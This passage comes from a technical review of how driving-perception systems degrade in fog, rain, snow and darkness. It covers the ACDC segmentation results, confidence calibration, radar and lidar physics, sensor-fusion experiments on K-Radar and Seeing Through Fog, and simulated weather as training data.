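Real weather did less harm in their tests. On BDD100K, a collection of driving videos, a detector trained in clear weather had an AP of 27.8 in clear weather, 27.6 in rain and 23.6 in snow. Another detector, trained on daytime images, had an AP of 30.0 by day and 21.5 at night. The rain result is weak evidence that rain is harmless, because many of the images labeled rainy show only a wet road.

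### The ACDC dataset

For *ACDC*, Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2021) drove around Switzerland recording fog, night, rain and snow separately, and kept only the stretches where the condition was intense. They then drove the same routes in clear daylight and used GPS to pair each frame with a clear view of the same place. The dataset has 4,006 labelled images, about 1,000 for each condition. Of the total, 2,000 form a test set with hidden labels.

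ACDC's annotators labelled each image in two stages. They first used the image alone and left blank any pixel they could not identify with certainty. Then they used the clear view of the same scene and the original video to fill in the blanks and correct mistakes. ACDC treats pixels whose label changed between the stages as unreadable. It therefore records both the correct labels and where a person could not reliably have assigned them from the image alone.

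Segmentation models of the time did badly on ACDC. HRNet, a strong one, had an mIoU of 80.4 on Cityscapes but 35.3 on ACDC when trained on Cityscapes alone. Training on ACDC raised its ACDC score to 75.0. The results for single classes fit the physics above. Among DeepLabv3+ networks each trained and tested on one condition, the score for people was lowest in fog, at 53.5, compared with 78.2 in snow. Road and pavement scored lowest in snow, which makes them hard to tell apart.

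### Scores from 2021 to 2026

Most of the progress since then has come from large pretrained encoders. An encoder turns an image into features for a network's later layers, and developers can train it on a huge, general collection of photographs before training it on any labelled street scenes. *Rein++* (2025) keeps such an encoder fixed and trains a small add-on, with about 1% as many parameters, on clear-weather Cityscapes images. The table gives mIoU on the ACDC test set. The last column pools all the images, so it is not the average of the other four.

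| Model | Labelled street scenes used in training | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefineNet, best clear-trained model in 2021 | clear | 46.4 | 29.0 | 52.6 | 43.3 | 43.7 |
| HRNet, 2021 | clear | 38.4 | 20.6 | 44.8 | 35.1 | 35.3 |
| HRNet, 2021 | ACDC weather | 74.7 | 65.3 | 77.7 | 76.3 | 75.0 |
| *Rein++*, 2025 | clear | 76.4 | 70.6 | 78.2 | 79.5 | 77.6 |
| LiDSeg, 2026 | computed fog, then ACDC weather | 74.0 | 64.6 | 78.6 | 77.2 | 75.1 |

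*Rein++*, whose labelled street scenes were all clear, now outperforms the best 2021 model trained on ACDC's own bad-weather images. It scores less than one point below 78.4, the highest score for a model trained with ACDC labels in the comparison by Leta and colleagues. In 2021, the best model trained on clear scenes was about 35 points below that score.

Unlabelled bad-weather images add little more. They bring *Rein++* to 78.4. In *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions*, Shapiro, Showgan and Mullick (2025) list SoMA, which they also class as using such images, at 78.8. In *ICM*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) report 75.7 with the newer DINOv3 encoder and call it the state of the art, but their comparison omits both of those results. Their model also scores only 77.4 on sky, compared with 96.1 for the 2021 HRNet trained on ACDC. LiDSeg's result is notable mainly for how little computation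 it needs. Its network has about 40 million parameters, compared with roughly 300 million in a large encoder, and processes 93 frames a second on a small onboard computer.

"Clear-trained" describes only the labelled street scenes used to train these encoders. Li and colleagues note that the photographs used for pretraining contain far fewer bad-weather images, but fog and snow are still present. Part of the improvement may come from this broader training distribution, so it would be too strong to conclude that the encoders generalise to weather they have never encountered.

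Results outside ACDC are also less impressive. *FisherTune* (2025) reports 82.2 on ACDC's snow for a clear-trained model with the DINOv2 encoder, but 56.9 on Foggy Zurich and 60.0 on Foggy Driving. Those two fog sets have 40 and 101 images, so the exact figures are unreliable, but a difference of over 20 points is hard to dismiss. A large encoder doesn't guarantee a good score either. In *U-SEG* (2026), DINOv2 models trained on Cityscapes did worse than an older ResNet-50, which the study attributes mainly to the lack of variety in Cityscapes.

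### Separating shift from lost signal

Researchers can help show why a camera model fails in bad weather, such as snow, by testing a model trained in clear weather on snow images, then training it on snow and testing it again. Any improvement reflects distribution shift, because the information the model needed must have been in the images already. The remaining gap from its clear-weather score is due to lost signal, harder scenes, or shift that the training failed to remove.

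HRNet lost 45.1 points between Cityscapes and ACDC, and training on ACDC recovered 39.7 of them. This suggests that distribution shift caused 88% of the loss, but the shift included more than weather. ACDC was recorded with a different camera on Swiss roads, and that camera was behind the windscreen in fog, rain and snow but in front of it at night and in clear weather. Training on ACDC also adapts the network to these differences, so the 39.7 points don't measure the effect of weather alone.

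Another experiment by Sakaridis and colleagues suggests that this matters a great deal. They trained DeepLabv3+ on one condition at a time and tested it on the others. On snow, the model trained in clear conditions scored 42.0 and the one trained on snow scored 70.5. A model trained only on fog scored 59.1, which is 60% of the improvement that came from training on snow. Similarly, training only on night images gave more than half of the improvement in fog that came from training on fog. Fog and darkness don't look much alike, but the camera and the region were the same. Training on any bad weather may also make a network rely less on fine texture, so the shared camera and roads may not explain all of the transfer.

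Shapiro and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison. They took Rein, the method behind *Rein++*, and trained one model on ACDC's clear images and another on its clear and bad-weather images together. These are mIoU scores on the validation set:

| Trained on | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow | Clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC, clear only | 83.48 | 57.81 | 78.65 | 76.97 | 78.57 |
| ACDC, all conditions | 85.53 | 62.12 | 82.35 | 82.54 | 78.82 |
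| Gain | 2.05 | 4.31 | 3.70 | 5.57 | 0.25 |

Both models have now been trained on images from this region and type of camera. The extra images barely helped in clear conditions, which serve as a control, so the other gains probably have to do with the weather or, in fog, rain and snow, with the windscreen. For a modern encoder, the shift that training can remove accounts for about 2 to 6 points, far less than the 40 points HRNet recovered.

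Night is the best case to examine because the camera was in front of the windscreen both at night and in clear weather. The model trained on clear weather scores 20.8 points lower at night than in clear weather, and training on bad weather recovers only about a fifth of that drop. The rest is not necessarily due to lost signal.

The fog results show that score differences between conditions don't measure the effect of weather alone. The clear-trained model scores about 5 points higher in fog than in clear weather. Fog can't add information to a picture, so the foggy images must be easier in some other way. An object detector that the team trained on all conditions has an even larger gap, with an AP of 53.0 in fog and 32.3 in clear weather. The night images could likewise be unusually hard for reasons other than darkness. On the larger test set, *Rein++* scores 70.6 at night, only 6 to 9 points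 below its scores in other conditions. The validation set has just 106 night images, and because mIoU gives every class equal weight, a few rare objects can change the score. In the earlier tests of DeepLabv3+, the night model scored 8.3 on trucks, while the models for other conditions scored above 60. Raising that one class to 65 would add 3 points to the night mIoU.

Adding computed fog to existing photographs allows clear and foggy versions of the same scene to be compared. In Leta and colleagues' results for Foggy Cityscapes, the score of a network called DDRNet falls from 77.8 in clear air to 56.1 in the densest fog. Their training method raises the foggy score to 74.1, recovering 83% of the loss. But a slightly wider DDRNet trained on the same sequence of foggy images, without their added guidance branch, reached only 57.8. That result alone would have suggested that lost signal caused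 nearly all of the drop. The drop that remains after training on fog is therefore only an upper limit on the effect of lost signal, and a better training method can lower it. Computed fog is also easier for a network than real fog because it is added to a photograph in which distant objects were clearly visible.

The pixels that ACDC's annotators could not read offer a check that does not require retraining. Sakaridis and colleagues devised a score that rewards a model for flagging these pixels and penalizes it for flagging readable ones. When they gave DeepLabv3+ a perfect map of the unreadable pixels, its score rose by 7.9 points at night, 4.4 in fog, and 1.5 in both rain and snow. The gain comes from pixels that the model had mislabelled and that people could not read. This suggests that darkness and fog destroy more of the information, while rain and snow mostly change how things look.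 The estimate is rough because a network may correctly label a pixel that a cautious annotator marked unreadable, or fail on a readable pixel because its surroundings are unreadable.

### Whether the camera model knows it is wrong

Confidence would be a useful warning if it fell as quickly as the network's accuracy. To test this, researchers sort predictions into groups of similar confidence and compare each group's average confidence with the share of its predictions that are right. If a detector gives 100 boxes a confidence of 0.9 and only 60 are right, the gap is 0.3. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by group size.

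In mild bad weather, a model's confidence can fall at about the right rate as its performance drops. *Online Domain Adaptation for Semantic Segmentation in Ever-Changing Conditions* (2022) studied rain of increasing intensity and found that, in the conditions closest to clear weather, calibration error stayed almost constant while performance dropped steadily. *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation* (2023) compared a large set of models under stronger shifts and found that the newer ones were much more accurate, but that models were still poorly calibrated.

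How much calibration worsens in bad conditions also depends on the type of detector. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026), Faster R-CNN's calibration error rose from 0.20 in clear weather to 0.28 in rain. The worst detector's error rose from 0.44 in clear weather to 0.58 at night, so most of it was already present in clear weather. Small YOLO detectors, which find and classify objects in a single step, stayed more consistent. Calibration error doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, so these figures alone don't establish that the detectors became overconfident.

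ACDC tests whether low confidence appears in the right places. Using the score that rewards flagging unreadable pixels, Sakaridis and colleagues compared DeepLabv3+'s own confidence with a map that declared 100% confidence everywhere. The constant map scored 70.0 and the network's confidence scored 67.8. The network lost points both for low confidence on pixels that people could read and for high confidence on pixels they could not. At night, the network's confidence scored 59.1 and the constant map 59.2, while a perfect map would have scored 67.1.

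Engineers can correct a network's confidence after training. A common method divides the network's raw scores by a number called the temperature before turning them into probabilities. Suppose the network is choosing between "road" and "pedestrian", and its raw score for road is higher by 3, which gives 95% confidence in road. A temperature of 3 shrinks the lead to 1 and the confidence to 73%, so the probability of a pedestrian rises from 5% to 27%. The label is still "road", but a planner could reasonably slow the car. *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation* (2026) found that well-designed corrections of this general kind usually help under artificial corruptions too.

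One temperature for the whole image may be too crude, so *DA-Cal* (2026) varies it across the image. When the method adapts a model from Cityscapes to ACDC, the road needs little correction, while partly hidden objects and distant structures need much more. The fog model would lead us to expect this, since contrast falls exponentially with distance. Large encoders do not remove the need for such corrections. *U-SEG* reports that DINOv2 models did very well on calibration and bad weather in the BRAVO competition, but in the study's own tests another encoder often did as well or better.

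Recalibration can lower the confidence score of a doubtful bounding box, but it can't recover a pedestrian the detector never reported. Michaelis and colleagues show an example in which added snow makes a detector miss an object that a person can still see clearly. A missed object has no box and therefore no confidence score, so it isn't counted in the detector's calibration error, and a monitor based on the confidence of reported boxes can't flag it.

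## Radar in bad weather and the combination of sensors

Fog barely weakens a car's radar signal, even when it leaves a lidar or camera with very little signal. The radar's waves are about 4 millimetres long, more than 4,000 times the wavelength of lidar light. Radar produces a coarse picture, so engineers usually combine it with other sensors.

### Why fog stops light but not radar

A droplet's effect on a wave depends on the droplet's size relative to the wavelength. Most fog droplets are larger than lidar's wavelength and scatter nearly all the light that hits them. Radar's wavelength is around a hundred or more times larger than the same droplets, so they scatter almost none of the radar wave, though they absorb a little of its energy as heat.

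For droplets 10 micrometres wide, standard scattering theory gives a loss rate about 400 times lower for 77 GHz radar than for light. In fog with an MOR of 50 metres, the extinction coefficient is 0.06 per metre for light and about 0.00015 for radar. Over 100 metres and back, 97% of the radar signal survives, compared with 0.0006% of the lidar signal. Fog with larger droplets holds more water at the same visibility, which could increase the radar loss several times, but the loss would still be small.

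Rain affects radar more because raindrops are often a millimetre or more across, close to the radar's wavelength. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for radio standards, publishes a formula for the loss in *Specific attenuation model for rain for use in prediction methods* (2005):

loss in decibels per kilometre = k × (rain rate)^α

Rain weakens a radar signal by kR^α decibels per kilometre, where R is the rain rate in millimetres per hour. For horizontally polarised waves at 77 GHz, k is 1.132 and α is 0.7177, so rain falling at 25 millimetres an hour weakens the signal by 1.132 × 25^0.7177, or 11.4 decibels per kilometre. The loss is 1.1 decibels over 100 metres and 2.3 decibels there and back, which leaves 59% of the power. Vertical polarisation gives nearly the same result.

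This loss has little effect on range. The radar's wave spreads out on its way to a pedestrian, who catches only part of the wide beam, and the echo spreads out again on the way back. The echo's power therefore falls as 1/R⁴, so a small reduction in distance makes up for a large loss of power. A radar that can just detect a pedestrian at 100 metres in clear air could do so at 89 metres in this rain, and at 76 metres in a cloudburst of 100 millimetres an hour. The formula covers the power lost along the path but not the unwanted echoes from the raindrops.

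### Radar's own weaknesses

*K-Radar* (Paek, Kong and Wijaya, 2022) presents a dataset recorded with a radar that separates directions 1° apart. At 80 metres, 1° spans 1.4 metres, so a pedestrian standing beside a parked car can merge with it in the radar data. One of the lidars on the same vehicle had a horizontal resolution of 0.18°, or 25 centimetres at that distance.

Many car radars also lack reliable height measurements and output only a few points per object, as *CLOCs-R* (Beuck, Nguyen and Dhakal, 2026) notes in its review of earlier work. These limitations can severely reduce detection accuracy. When *K-Radar* was written, the best lidar detector on nuScenes, a widely used driving dataset, had a mean AP of 69.7, while the best radar detector had 4.9.

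Radar has particular trouble with stationary objects. It measures speed only along the line between the sensor and the object. If a car is travelling at 13.4 metres per second, a stopped lorry and a road sign straight ahead both approach it at that speed. Without height information, the radar may not distinguish a lorry in the lane from a sign above the road. Software that ignores echoes matching the car's own speed will also ignore the lorry. A pedestrian stepping off the kerb may also be hard to distinguish from the kerb, because they are walking across the radar's line of sight and, apart from their swinging limbs, have almost the same measured speed.

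Radio waves can also bounce off the road, a guardrail or the car's own bonnet before they return. These indirect echoes make a false object appear farther away than the real one, or in the wrong direction. Paek and colleagues mounted their radar on the front grille to avoid reflections from the bonnet. Wet surfaces reflect radio waves more strongly than dry ones, so rain can strengthen these false objects and add other unwanted echoes, known as clutter.

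Water on the radar's cover may weaken the signal more than water in the air. By the usual figures for water at this frequency, a film of near-freezing water a tenth of a millimetre thick absorbs roughly 40% of the power on each pass. Only about a third of the echo remains after both passes, a greater loss than 100 metres of heavy rain would cause. Dry snow and ice absorb far less, so wet snow near the freezing point is probably the worst case.

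### Radar and lidar compared in snow

The K-Radar dataset contains 35,000 frames from 58 drives in South Korea, with most of the bad weather recorded in Gangwon, the country's snowiest province. Its "4D" radar measures height as well as distance, horizontal direction and speed. Paek and colleagues trained one detector on radar data and another on lidar data, then compared how well they detected cars. In normal weather the lidar detector did slightly better, with an average precision of 52.3 compared with 49.9 for the radar detector. The lidar detector's score fell to 22.7 in sleet and 29.7 in heavy snow, while the radar detector scored 41.5 and 44.5.

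Lidar lost much of its performance because sleet froze and heavy snow piled up on its window, hiding cars directly ahead. In rain, when drops slid off the window, lidar outscored radar, 44.5 to 42.0. A heater or wiper might therefore have removed much of radar's advantage.

A better lidar network can also reverse the ranking of lidar and radar. Paek and Kong (2025), in *Availability-aware Sensor Fusion via Unified Canonical Space*, report single-sensor scores on K-Radar of 52.9 for lidar and 43.1 for radar in heavy snow, and 53.4 and 49.1 in sleet. In the same table, lidar scores 73.1 and radar 37.6 in normal weather. Radar's score did not fall in snow, but its score in normal weather was only about half of lidar's. On a wider stretch of road, radar was slightly ahead for cars in heavy snow and well ahead for buses and trucks.

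The labels may favour radar somewhat. Annotators normally drew boxes around lidar points, but where snow had removed those points, they used the radar data and a dashboard camera. A car that didn't show up clearly in the lidar, radar or camera data could be missing from the labels. The scores also leave out pedestrians, whose radar echoes are usually much weaker than those of cars.

### The *Seeing Through Fog* experiment

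A network that combines radar and lidar should do better than one that uses either alone, if radar works when lidar doesn't and lidar gives the detail that radar lacks. Bijelic, Gruber and colleagues (2019), three of whom had tested lidars in the French fog chamber, examined this idea in *Seeing Through Fog Without Seeing Fog*. They drove 10,000 kilometres through Germany, Sweden, Denmark and Finland, mostly in winter weather, recorded 1.4 million frames and labelled every hundredth frame. The labelled frames include about 5,500 in clear weather, 1,000 in light fog, 1,000 in dense fog with visibility below 100 metres, and 4,000 in snow or rain.

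The car carried ordinary cameras, two lidars, a 77 GHz radar and a gated camera. The gated camera lights the scene with a laser flash and opens its shutter after a short delay, so it misses most of the light reflected by nearby droplets. The team trained its networks only on clear weather, including at night, so bad weather was new to all of them except two comparison methods that adapted to samples of it. The test locations did not overlap with the training routes.

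The team's fusion network processes the data from each sensor in a separate branch, and the branches exchange information at several stages. To control this exchange, the network uses the local entropy of each sensor's data, a measure of how varied the values are. For each patch of 16 by 16 pixels, the entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of pixels with value i, from 0 to 255. A patch of uniform grey fog has an entropy of 0. A patch split evenly between two values has an entropy of 1, and the maximum is 8, when all 256 values are equally common. The network turns the entropy into a multiplier between 0 and 1 and applies it to the sensor's features at that spot. During training, the team also switched off sensors at random and set their entropy to zero, which taught the network to manage without them.

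Entropy is an imperfect measure of reliability. Scattered echoes from snowflakes can raise it without adding information about the road, and a clean white lorry can have low entropy. The method's advantage is that it needs no examples of bad weather.

The table gives AP for cars at the benchmark's moderate difficulty level.

| Detector | Clear | Light fog | Dense fog | Snow or rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
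| Camera only | 75.8 | 78.5 | 78.3 | 74.4 |
| Gated camera only | 62.0 | 69.6 | 66.8 | 61.3 |
| Lidar only | 57.3 | 54.8 | 25.2 | 52.3 |
| Radar only | 8.5 | 13.2 | 13.6 | 11.0 |
| Simple fusion at the start | 76.6 | 78.2 | 69.2 | 73.7 |
| Simple fusion at the end | 78.0 | 78.7 | 68.5 | 75.3 |
| Repeated exchange, no entropy | 80.3 | 81.1 | 77.3 | 79.1 |
| Repeated exchange with entropy | 85.6 | 88.0 | 81.5 | 83.7 |

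In dense fog, both simple fusion networks did 9 to 10 points worse than the camera alone, although they had camera data plus data from three other sensors. The full method beat them by more than 12 points but beat the camera by only 3.2, and it did no better than the camera on cars the benchmark rates as easy.

The repeated exchange seems to have protected against fog more than entropy did. Even without entropy, the model with repeated exchange scored about 8 points above simple fusion in dense fog, compared with 2 to 4 points above it in clear weather. Adding entropy raised the moderate score by 4.2 points in dense fog and by 5.3 in clear weather.

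The results also provide little evidence about radar. The network received at most 100 radar targets per frame, without height information, and had to draw boxes on a camera image. Bijelic and colleagues attribute the rise in the radar score in fog to simpler scenes with fewer hidden cars. Simpler scenes may also explain why the camera did as well in dense fog as in clear air.

### How a network learns to depend on one sensor

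In clear weather, the camera and lidar nearly always agree, so a network can weight them in many ways and still fit its training data. Suppose a network multiplies the lidar's evidence for a car by 0.8 and the camera's by 0.2, adds the results, and reports a car if the total is above 0.5. In clear air, both kinds of evidence are 1 when a car is there and 0 when it isn't, so the network is always right. In fog, the lidar's evidence drops to 0, so the total is only 0.2 and the network misses a car that is still visible to the camera.

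A network with the weights swapped would have detected the car, with a total of 0.8. But both networks are perfect on the clear-weather data, so training does not favour the one that works in fog. It may even favour heavy use of lidar, because lidar measures distance more accurately and training rewards well-placed boxes.

A network's design can create the same dependence. AVOD, a camera-lidar detector that Bijelic and colleagues tested, concentrates during training on candidate boxes that contain many lidar points. Its AP fell from 58.7 in clear weather to 26.3 in dense fog, almost the same as lidar alone. Frustum PointNet looks for objects in the camera image before it uses the lidar, and its AP fell only from 75.9 to 73.6. But that order would be a disadvantage at night or behind a dirty lens, because lidar can't restore an object that the camera stage missed.

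### Fusion results from 2025 and 2026

Paek and Kong dealt with this dependence by training on every combination of camera, lidar and radar, including each one alone. Their network converts the data from each sensor into a common format and then weights the sensors patch by patch. The last stage gets input in the same format even if a sensor is missing.

Park, Jeong and Yoon (2026), in *RAF*, added a camera to existing lidar-radar networks, including L4DR. They labelled whole images as clean, partly blocked or fully blocked by weather. From these labels, their network learned to estimate the reliability of each part of an image and reduce the camera's contribution where reliability is low. Both teams used K-Radar, and the table gives AP for cars at a strict setting, which requires a box to overlap the real car by at least half.

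| Network | Sensors | Normal | Fog | Sleet | Heavy snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L4DR | lidar, radar | 53.0 | 73.2 | 46.2 | 37.0 |
| Park and colleagues | camera, lidar, radar | 59.4 | 79.3 | 45.9 | 37.8 |
| Paek and Kong | lidar, radar | 64.6 | 79.6 | 70.0 | 66.7 |
| Paek and Kong | camera, lidar, radar | 71.8 | 79.4 | 67.5 | 66.4 |

Paek and Kong's network has by far the best scores in sleet and heavy snow, and loses only about 5 points between normal weather and heavy snow. Its camera contributes nothing in heavy snow. The high fog scores are less impressive than they seem because the foggy drives were on mountain roads and beside roadside parking, while much of the normal driving was on highways and city streets.

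The clearest evidence for combining sensors comes from running this network with different sensors switched off. On the wider stretch of road, with a looser overlap rule, its AP for cars in heavy snow was 54.5 with lidar, 56.5 with radar and 65.4 with both. For buses and trucks, the scores were 37.8, 51.2 and 68.9. In normal weather, adding radar to lidar raised the car score only from 73.0 to 77.7.

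Lidar remained the most important sensor overall. The network's total score for cars fell from 79.3 to 77.6 with damaged camera data, but to 58.9 with damaged lidar data. A camera and radar therefore probably cannot simply replace lidar, although *RadarXFormer* (2026) reports a camera-radar network that outperformed several lidar and camera-lidar detectors overall. When Park and colleagues added lidar to a different camera-radar network, its AP for box positions seen from above rose from 41.5 to 66.4 overall, and from 40.4 to 49.1 in heavy snow.

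These networks had already trained on snow and fog, unlike the one in *Seeing Through Fog*. In *Open-Weather Robust 3D Detection via Dual-Critic Diffusion Alignment*, Li, Geng and colleagues (2026) retrained L4DR on only K-Radar's normal weather, rain and sleet. Its bird's-eye-view AP in heavy snow was then 31.7, compared with 53.8 in the standard test. Part of that drop probably came from less training data, since its score in normal weather also fell, from 76.8 to 68.3, but the drop in heavy snow was more than twice as large. The team's own method, which uses radar to help repair damaged lidar features, raised the heavy-snow score to only 35.9. Adding radar therefore doesn't remove the need for training data from the weather the car will drive in.

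### When one storm affects every sensor

People usually argue for redundancy by multiplying failure probabilities. If two sensors each fail 1% of the time and their failures are independent, they fail together 0.01 × 0.01 of the time, or 1 hour in 10,000.

Now suppose all the failures happen in the same 2% of hours, during storms. There are 200 stormy hours in 10,000, so a sensor that fails 1% of the time overall fails in half of them. If the failures are otherwise independent, both sensors fail in a quarter of the stormy hours, which is 50 hours instead of 1. If slush covers both sensors at the same time, they fail together for 100 hours.

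Engineers call this common-cause failure. More generally, the probability that both sensors fail is

P(both fail) = Σ P(w) × p₁(w) × p₂(w)

where P(w) is the share of time spent in weather w, and p₁(w) and p₂(w) are the sensors' failure rates in that weather. The formula assumes that the sensors fail independently within each kind of weather, so a shared cause such as slush would add to the result.

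A third sensor with the same weakness would help much less than the usual calculation suggests. If the sensors failed independently, it would cut joint failures by a factor of 100, from 1 hour to 36 seconds. In the storm example, it would only halve them, from 50 hours to 25. Using a different kind of sensor as the second one helps far more. If that sensor still fails 1% of the time, but equally often in every kind of weather, both sensors fail together for only 200 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 1 hour. This is the strongest argument for adding radar to lidar, since fog that disables lidar barely weakens radar.

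Snow is less favourable for combining sensors because it can cover them all at once. After a five-minute drive in heavy snow, Paek and colleagues photographed their car with snow over the front camera, the lidar and the radar, although the radar still returned useful data. They recommend considering snow when choosing sensor positions and adding equipment such as lidar wipers.

Park and colleagues' results also suggest that different sensors tend to fail at the same time. L4DR's AP from above was 77.0 in drives with a clean camera image and 59.0 in drives where weather had completely blocked the image. L4DR doesn't use a camera, so the blocked lens can't have caused the drop. A second lidar-radar network fell from 68.8 to 38.8. The roads and traffic differed between the two groups of drives, so weather may not explain the whole difference, but lidar and radar seem to have performed worst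 when the car most needed them to replace its camera.

### When the sensors disagree

The redundancy calculation assumes that the car perceives the road correctly as long as one sensor works. If the software needs both sensors, two independent 1% failure rates give a combined rate of almost 2%, worse than with one sensor. Opponents of extra sensors similarly argue that conflicting data create ambiguity the software must resolve. Tesla, which removed radar from its cars, is the best-known company to favour cameras alone.

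Suppose the radar reports a stopped car ahead and the camera does not. Before either reading, the probability of a stopped car is 1 in 1,000. The radar detects 90% of stopped cars and gives a false alarm 1% of the time when the lane is empty, so its warning multiplies the odds by 90. In clear air the camera misses 1% of stopped cars, so its failure to detect one divides the odds by about 100. The probability of a stopped car is then about 1 in 1,100, and braking would be a mistake. In fog, where the camera might miss 60% of stopped cars, the same readings give a probability of about 1 in 20, which is high enough to justify slowing down.

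A conflict between the camera and the radar is therefore useful only if the software can estimate how reliable each sensor is at that moment. Always using the camera's reading makes the radar useless in fog, and always using the radar's makes the car brake for road signs.

Experiments suggest that combining sensors badly can reduce accuracy. When Park and colleagues added a camera to L4DR and retrained the whole network, bird's-eye-view average precision (AP) rose from 77.0 to 81.5 in drives with clean images but fell from 59.0 to 55.6 in drives with fully blocked ones. In the second lidar-radar network, adding the blocked camera cut AP from 38.8 to 25.4. Beuck and colleagues describe tests on the aiMotive dataset in which adding radar to lidar raised AP beyond 75 metres at night from 46.4 to 55.0 but reduced accuracy in heavy rain, which the researchers who ran the tests blamed on their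 simple fusion method.

Better fusion methods seem to remove most of this harm. With Park and colleagues' reliability estimates, blocking the camera left L4DR's score unchanged at 59.0 and the other network's almost unchanged at 38.4. But the estimates had to be trained directly. When the network learned the weighting from detection results alone, L4DR's overall score was 76.4, lower than the 78.6 it reached with no weighting. In Paek and Kong's tests, results with a damaged camera were no worse than with no camera. *FogDrive* found that adding radar to a camera and lidar improved detection at every fog density. However, its synthetic fog does not degrade the radar data, so the experiment could not test what happens when the radar is wrong.

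Extra sensors also take computing time. Adding the camera slowed Paek and Kong's network from 20.5 to 13.5 frames a second, still faster than the 10 scans a second that a typical lidar produces. Park and colleagues' version of L4DR slowed from 5.4 to 4.2 frames a second on the same model of graphics card, which is too slow to process every scan.

None of these experiments measures how often a disagreement between sensors makes a car brake unnecessarily. AP counts a false box the same whether it appears for one frame or is part of a series long enough to trigger the brakes. A direct test would record all the sensors on the same drives, run the full driving software with and without radar, and count false braking and missed hazards.

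## Artificial fog and snow as training and test data

Dense fog is rare and keeps people off the roads, so labelled recordings of traffic in it are scarce. Developers have plenty of labelled clear-weather scenes, and software can add fog to these while keeping the labels. They use the altered scenes to train and test detectors. The training is useful only if it improves detection in real fog, and the tests are useful only if their scores predict those in real fog.

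### Adding fog to a lidar scan

Hahner, Sakaridis and colleagues (2021), in *Fog Simulation on Real LiDAR Point Clouds for 3D Object Detection*, published a method that several later projects adopted. It takes a clear-weather scan and treats each point separately. For a point at distance R with brightness i, the algorithm has three steps:

1. Weaken the object's echo to i × exp(−2aR), using the loss factor from the lidar range equation.
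2. Compute the fog's own echo, by adding up the light that droplets between the car and the object would scatter back. The software does this at 10-centimetre intervals and finds the distance at which the fog's echo peaks.
3. Keep the stronger echo. If the object wins, its point stays in place but gets dimmer. If the fog wins, the point moves along its ray to the fog's peak. A random factor between ½ and 2 then shifts it, because otherwise all the false points would lie on a neat circle around the car.

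The ratio of the fog's echo to the object's grows roughly as R² × exp(2aR). At an MOR of 50 metres, moving an object from 15 to 30 metres away makes this ratio about 24 times larger.

The algorithm calculates the laser's power from each point's brightness, assuming that every surface has the same reflectivity, so the brightness cancels out of the comparison in step 3. A black coat and a white van at the same distance therefore disappear at the same fog density, but in the French fog chamber, black boards disappeared first. The algorithm also can't add droplets to a ray that returned nothing in clear air, such as one pointing at open sky, although real fog often produces false points there.

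Hahner and colleagues trained five detectors on 3,469 clear scenes from the Seeing Through Fog dataset, with and without simulated fog of random density. They then tested the detectors on 786 scenes of real dense fog. The table shows average precision (AP) for cars.

| Detector | Clear weather, clear training | Real dense fog, clear training | Real dense fog, simulated fog in training |
|---|---|---|---|
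| PV-RCNN | 77.1 | 46.0 | 47.4 |
| PointRCNN | 76.5 | 45.0 | 48.0 |
| SECOND | 75.2 | 43.0 | 44.0 |
| Part-A² | 73.8 | 38.2 | 42.8 |
| PointPillars | 74.6 | 35.2 | 39.1 |

Training on simulated fog improved every detector, by 2.8 points on average. This closed about 8% of the average gap between clear weather and dense fog, which was 34 points. Much of the remaining gap may be due to lost signal. For pedestrians, three detectors improved and two got about a point worse.

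A cruder fog model, which Bijelic and colleagues had fitted to measurements in a 30-metre chamber, raised the car scores by 1.9 points on average. The more physically accurate model raised them further, but the cruder one gave most of the gain.

### Adding snowflakes and a wet road

Fog droplets are so numerous that a simulation can use their average effect, but a given laser pulse may hit a snowflake or miss them all. *LiDAR Snowfall Simulation for Robust 3D Object Detection* (Hahner, Sakaridis and colleagues, 2022) therefore simulates individual flakes placed at random around the car, with their number and size depending on the snowfall rate. For each pulse, the software calculates which flakes are in the beam and what share of it each one blocks. The strength of a flake's echo is proportional to this share and to the flake's reflectivity, and inversely proportional to the square of its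 distance. The strongest echo determines the point recorded for that pulse.

Suppose a snowflake 3 millimetres wide is 5 metres away, where the simulated beam is 15 millimetres wide. The flake blocks a fifth of the beam. With a reflectivity of 0.9, it returns an echo of 0.9 × 0.2 / 5² = 0.0072 in arbitrary units. The other four fifths of the beam reaches a car 30 metres away with a reflectivity of 0.5, which returns an echo of 0.5 × 0.8 / 30² = 0.0004. The flake's echo is stronger, so the lidar reports the flake. If the same flake were 25 metres away, it would block only 4% of the beam, and the car's echo would be about nine times as strong as the flake's.

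The method also simulates wet ground. A film of water makes the road reflect partly like a mirror, so more of the pulse bounces away from the car. The software reduces the brightness of each road point according to the water's depth and deletes the point if its brightness falls below the sensor's noise level.

The team added simulated snow to every tenth training scene and tested seven detectors on 1,404 scenes of real heavy snowfall, averaging three training runs for each detector. When the simulation included both snow and wet ground, AP for cars rose by 0.5 to 2.1 points. The best detector, PV-RCNN, improved from 39.7 to 41.8, compared with 45.4 in clear weather. These scores use a stricter overlap rule than the fog results. On average, the simulation closed about a fifth of the gap between clear weather and heavy snow.

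Simulating more of the physics did not always help here either, since four of the seven detectors did better in heavy snow when their training scenes had simulated flakes but no wet road. Training on simulated fog mostly did not help in snow, and it lowered PV-RCNN's score to 38.2. Deleting snow points with the DROR filter lowered all seven detectors' heavy-snow scores, which is further evidence against relying on such filters.

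### Simulated weather compared with real weather in training

Both experiments compared simulated bad weather with no bad weather. In *ReaLiTy and LADS*, Anand, Lohani and colleagues (2026) also included real snow. They trained PV-RCNN on sets of 4,000 lidar scans and tested it on CADC, the Canadian winter dataset. They took their clear scans from KITTI, a widely used dataset recorded in Germany, and used KITTI scans to make their simulated snow.

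| Training scans | AP for cars in real snow |
|---|---|
| Clear | 6.8 |
| Simulated snow | 28.4 |
| Half clear, half real snow | 32.6 |
| Half simulated snow, half real snow | 39.5 |
| Real snow | 47.9 |

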